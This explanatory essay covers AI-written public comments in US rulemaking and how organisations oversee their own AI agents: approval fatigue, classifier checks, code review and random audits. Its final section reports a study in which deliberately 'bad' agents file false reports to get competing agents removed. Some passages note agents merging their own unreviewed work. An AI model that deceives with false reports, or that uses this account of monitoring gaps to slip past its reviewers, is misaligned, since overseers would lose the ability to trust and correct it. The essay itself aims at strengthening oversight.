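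Aida would at least require agencies to disclose when they use AI to handle comments, perhaps including the models and prompts. Without disclosure, a commenter whose argument got no answer can't tell whether an official dismissed it or never saw it. Agencies already publish inventories of their AI systems, but another Notice & Comment post argues that the public may be entitled to more detail in each rulemaking. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that experts at a July 2026 panel said federal employees had been using AI to develop regulations for years.

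### ACUS's advice and the pending bill

In its 2021 recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, ACUS advises agencies to use software that finds duplicates and to consider posting a single example of identical comments or reporting how many there were. It also suggests flagging computer-generated comments and telling the public what kinds of comment would help most.

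ACUS did not settle whether mass comments are worth having. Some participants wanted to discourage them because rulemaking is "not supposed to be a plebiscite". Others thought they could reveal public values or people's willingness to comply with a rule. The advice on flagging is also out of date. When ACUS wrote it, a computer-generated comment was one that software produced and submitted without a person's involvement. Few people then had access to a chatbot that could help them write their own.

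ACUS also describes reCAPTCHA, a test that Regulations.gov uses to tell people from automated programs. Such a test could stop simple software like the student's in 2017 if every way of submitting a comment required it. But a person can pass the test and then paste in AI-written text or sign with a stranger's name.

Congress is considering a bill that relies partly on the same kind of check. The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and adopt a public policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. GAO would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are.

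As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would also have let agencies post one representative copy of a mass comment with a count of the others, much as ACUS had suggested. The committee dropped this option. Labels would still help people search a docket but wouldn't reduce the number of comments in it.

The bill defines mass comments as "identical, or substantively identical", which seems broad enough to include letters that AI has reworded, though agencies would still have to recognise them. The bill states that it doesn't affect how agencies consider mass comments, but it doesn't say the same about computer-generated ones. An agency might therefore try to give a comment less weight because AI wrote most of it. A court would then have to decide whether the older duty to consider relevant comments allows that.

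The House Oversight Committee approved the bill on 22 July 2026 by 24 votes to 19. Only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1, although the bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, said in the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that he had changed the text to address the minority's concerns. The committee vote is the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in May 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024).

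A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would go further and let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. It would specify that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's open meetings and public records laws. This definition is easy to apply to an agent that comments on its own initiative but much harder to apply to the retired nurse, a member of the public whose letter may look exactly like the agent's.

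## Human attention in the oversight of AI agents

Staff at an organisation that runs its own AI agents have to review the agents' code, proposed actions and research results, even though none of this work comes from outsiders. Agents can produce it faster than people can check it, so the staff's attention limits how much of it the organisation can safely use.

An organisation has more control over its own AI agents than an open source project has over outsiders. It knows which agent sent each piece of work, so an agent can't escape a bad record by opening a new account. It can also limit or stop the agent, change its instructions or, if it develops the model, change its training. But its staff may see hundreds of harmless requests from the same agent and start approving them by habit.

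### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can delete files, publish code and change live systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for its user's approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those users probably just wanted a different approach, but they had evidently read the plan.

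Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

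People caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to read every request.

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agents run for longer. But even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

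Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Frequent requests also lead people to turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. In practice, the alternative to an automatic check is therefore often no check.

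The classifier still lets 11% of dangerous commands through, as Willison pointed out. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and an organisation can save their attention for those changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. With 200 actions a day, that person would see 20 requests, well short of the fiftieth, by which point the testers were missing almost everything.

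Experienced users seem to redirect their attention in a similar way. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a second-hand summary of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent do everything without asking for approval about 20% of the time, and experienced users over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have become better at noticing trouble, or their agents may simply have done more in each turn.

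An organisation should be careful about training agents on these approvals. If staff approve most dangerous commands, training that treats approval as success will reward those commands too.

### Review of agents' code

Approving fewer actions by hand can create more work at the next stage. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If that increase reached a team whose reviewers were already busy 85% of the time, they would need 106% of their available hours. (Teams that adopt auto mode may have been more productive anyway.)

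Much agent-written code seems to get no human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. AI agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place, and the people involved were often steering the agent rather than judging its work independently.

A high merge rate can hide a lack of human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, reports that 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests were merged, compared with 80.5% for GitHub Copilot and 43.3% for Google's Jules. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means that the agent merged its own work. A ranking by merge rate may therefore partly measure how much freedom users give each agent.

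When people do review agents' code, they take somewhat longer to reach a decision. Zhong and colleagues, also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Haider and Zimmermann, cited in the same paper, examined 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests, about six per pull request. Besides asking whether the code worked, reviewers often raised problems with documentation, style, tests and security.

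These records show only what reviewers noticed. To find out what they missed, an organisation could plant known faults in some changes, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands, or trace later failures back to the changes that caused them.

Merging agents' work without reading it is still risky, even with the best current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

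### Research: more ideas than people can test

A programmer can often test a code change within minutes, but a research idea may take months to test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

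Limited review attention explains only part of the backlog. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. A biologist with 50 plausible ideas about a protein may be able to read them all in an afternoon but have laboratory time to test only two. A filter for nonsense won't help much, because any of the 50 could be valid. The biologist still has to choose the two most worth testing.

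In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI can make this kind of choice. They had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who were strongly confident.

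The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would do so 77% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had too few pairs of proposals to rank the models reliably.

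Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Models therefore seem least reliable when an organisation asks them to pick the best of several answers to one question.

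Human judgment is less reliable than the 77% suggests, because Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. They estimated that agreement before the discussions was 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that researchers had roughly ten minutes per proposal and that the models were allowed little reasoning. An organisation may therefore get better decisions by giving reviewers more time and having them discuss their disagreements, but they can then judge fewer proposals.

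AI does better when the outcome is measurable. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for tasks with measurable results. A research group could therefore let agents choose experiments to make a program faster, while people decide which research questions to pursue.

Scientists already seem to give more attention to an AI's output when their request is harder. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. On average, they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may also have checked some of the other answers outside the chat.

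### Budgets, trust and evidence

A rate limit for outsiders counts submissions because a project can't control how outsiders produce them. An organisation can instead give each of its own agents a weekly budget of reviewers' time. If a team has 20 hours a week for review and runs ten agents, it can give each agent 120 minutes. That is enough for four changes that take 30 minutes each to review, or eight if the operator gets the agent to send smaller, better-tested changes that take 15 minutes each. When the budget runs out, the operator can pause the agent instead of letting a queue build up.

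The budget should reflect the time a proper review takes, not the time reviewers actually spend. Otherwise, an agent whose reviewers approve everything within a minute will seem very efficient.

Fees and deposits are less useful because an agent has no money of its own to lose. A company could still charge review hours to the department that runs the agent, so that the department has a reason to send less.

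Reputation carries over better, as long as the organisation keeps a separate record for each type of task. Correcting 200 documentation pages without a mistake shows very little about an agent's ability to change a payment system. Even for documentation, if a random sample of n pages contains no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 pages that is 1.5%, or 150 faulty pages in every 10,000.

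A record also loses value when the operator changes the model or its instructions, so the organisation can return to closer checking until the new version has its own record. An organisation that runs 50 copies of the same model can combine their results and learn faster, but a weakness in one copy is probably in all of them.

Machine-checkable evidence may carry over best, because the organisation can choose the tests and run them itself. Its value depends on the field. As Codreanu told Hall, a computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but checking a prediction about a protein requires someone to make the protein and test it in a living system.

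### What a random audit can find

An organisation that trusts an agent enough to stop reading all its work can still check a random sample. Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, ten of them bad, and a reviewer checks 5%, or 50 outputs. Each bad output has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

This assumes the reviewer recognises every bad output in the sample. The table also shows the chance for a reviewer who recognises only half of them, and the review hours needed at 30 minutes per output.

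| Outputs checked | Hours | Chance of catching at least one | Same, if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 40% | 22% |
| 100 | 50 | 65% | 40% |
| 260 | 130 | 95% | 75% |

A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who recognised only 13.6%, would have a 7% chance of catching anything in a sample of 50. Auditors therefore need enough time and few enough cases to stay alert.

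A 5% audit is much better at revealing a continuing problem than at removing bad outputs. On average, it catches only one bad output in twenty. But if the agents produce ten bad outputs in every thousand, auditing 5% of each of six batches of a thousand has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The organisation can then find out which agent produced it, pause that agent and recheck its similar work.

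Checking risky work more often also helps. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 outputs affect live systems, and eight of the ten bad ones are among them. If the reviewer spends 40 of the 50 checks there, the chance of catching at least one bad output rises to over 98%. The other ten checks should still sample the remaining 900 outputs at random, in case the organisation is wrong about where the risk lies.

### Agents that report one another

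Agents could also check one another and tell staff about problems, but staff would then have to judge the reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such a system in three simulations, in which agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half of the agents were "bad", either because they were trained on unrelated harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, or because they were told to win at all costs.

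At first, any report removed the accused agent from the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, bad agents given harmful training filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad agent reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others reduced its own catch.

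Having a small language model check each report before removing any agent generally helped, but the amount of checking grew in proportion to the number of reports. An agent whose false report failed could also file another in the next round without penalty. Removing agents whose reports failed deterred this, but it punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reliability score. If v of its past reports were valid and f were false, the score is

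(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new agent starts at 2/3. The model checks an accused agent only when the scores of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. In a stricter version, each false report counts more than the one before, and f becomes

k(1 + 2 + … + f)

where k sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose k is 3. An agent with four valid reports and four false ones scores 0.55 under the simple rule but only 0.16 under the strict one, so it would take five such agents to trigger a check. An agent with four valid reports and one false one still scores 0.6. But even that agent now needs someone else to support its next report, so the rule can delay action on a true one.

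The strict rule ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. In eight of the 12, it also required less checking than verifying every report, though in one it required 71% more.

False reports only used more computing because a model checked them. They could exhaust a human verifier much sooner. If 16 agents each filed one false report a day and each report took 15 minutes to check, checking them would take a staff member four hours a day. Reliability scores would reduce this load, and removing the incentive to file false reports could too. An organisation doesn't have to make its own agents compete, so it can avoid rewarding one agent when another is removed.
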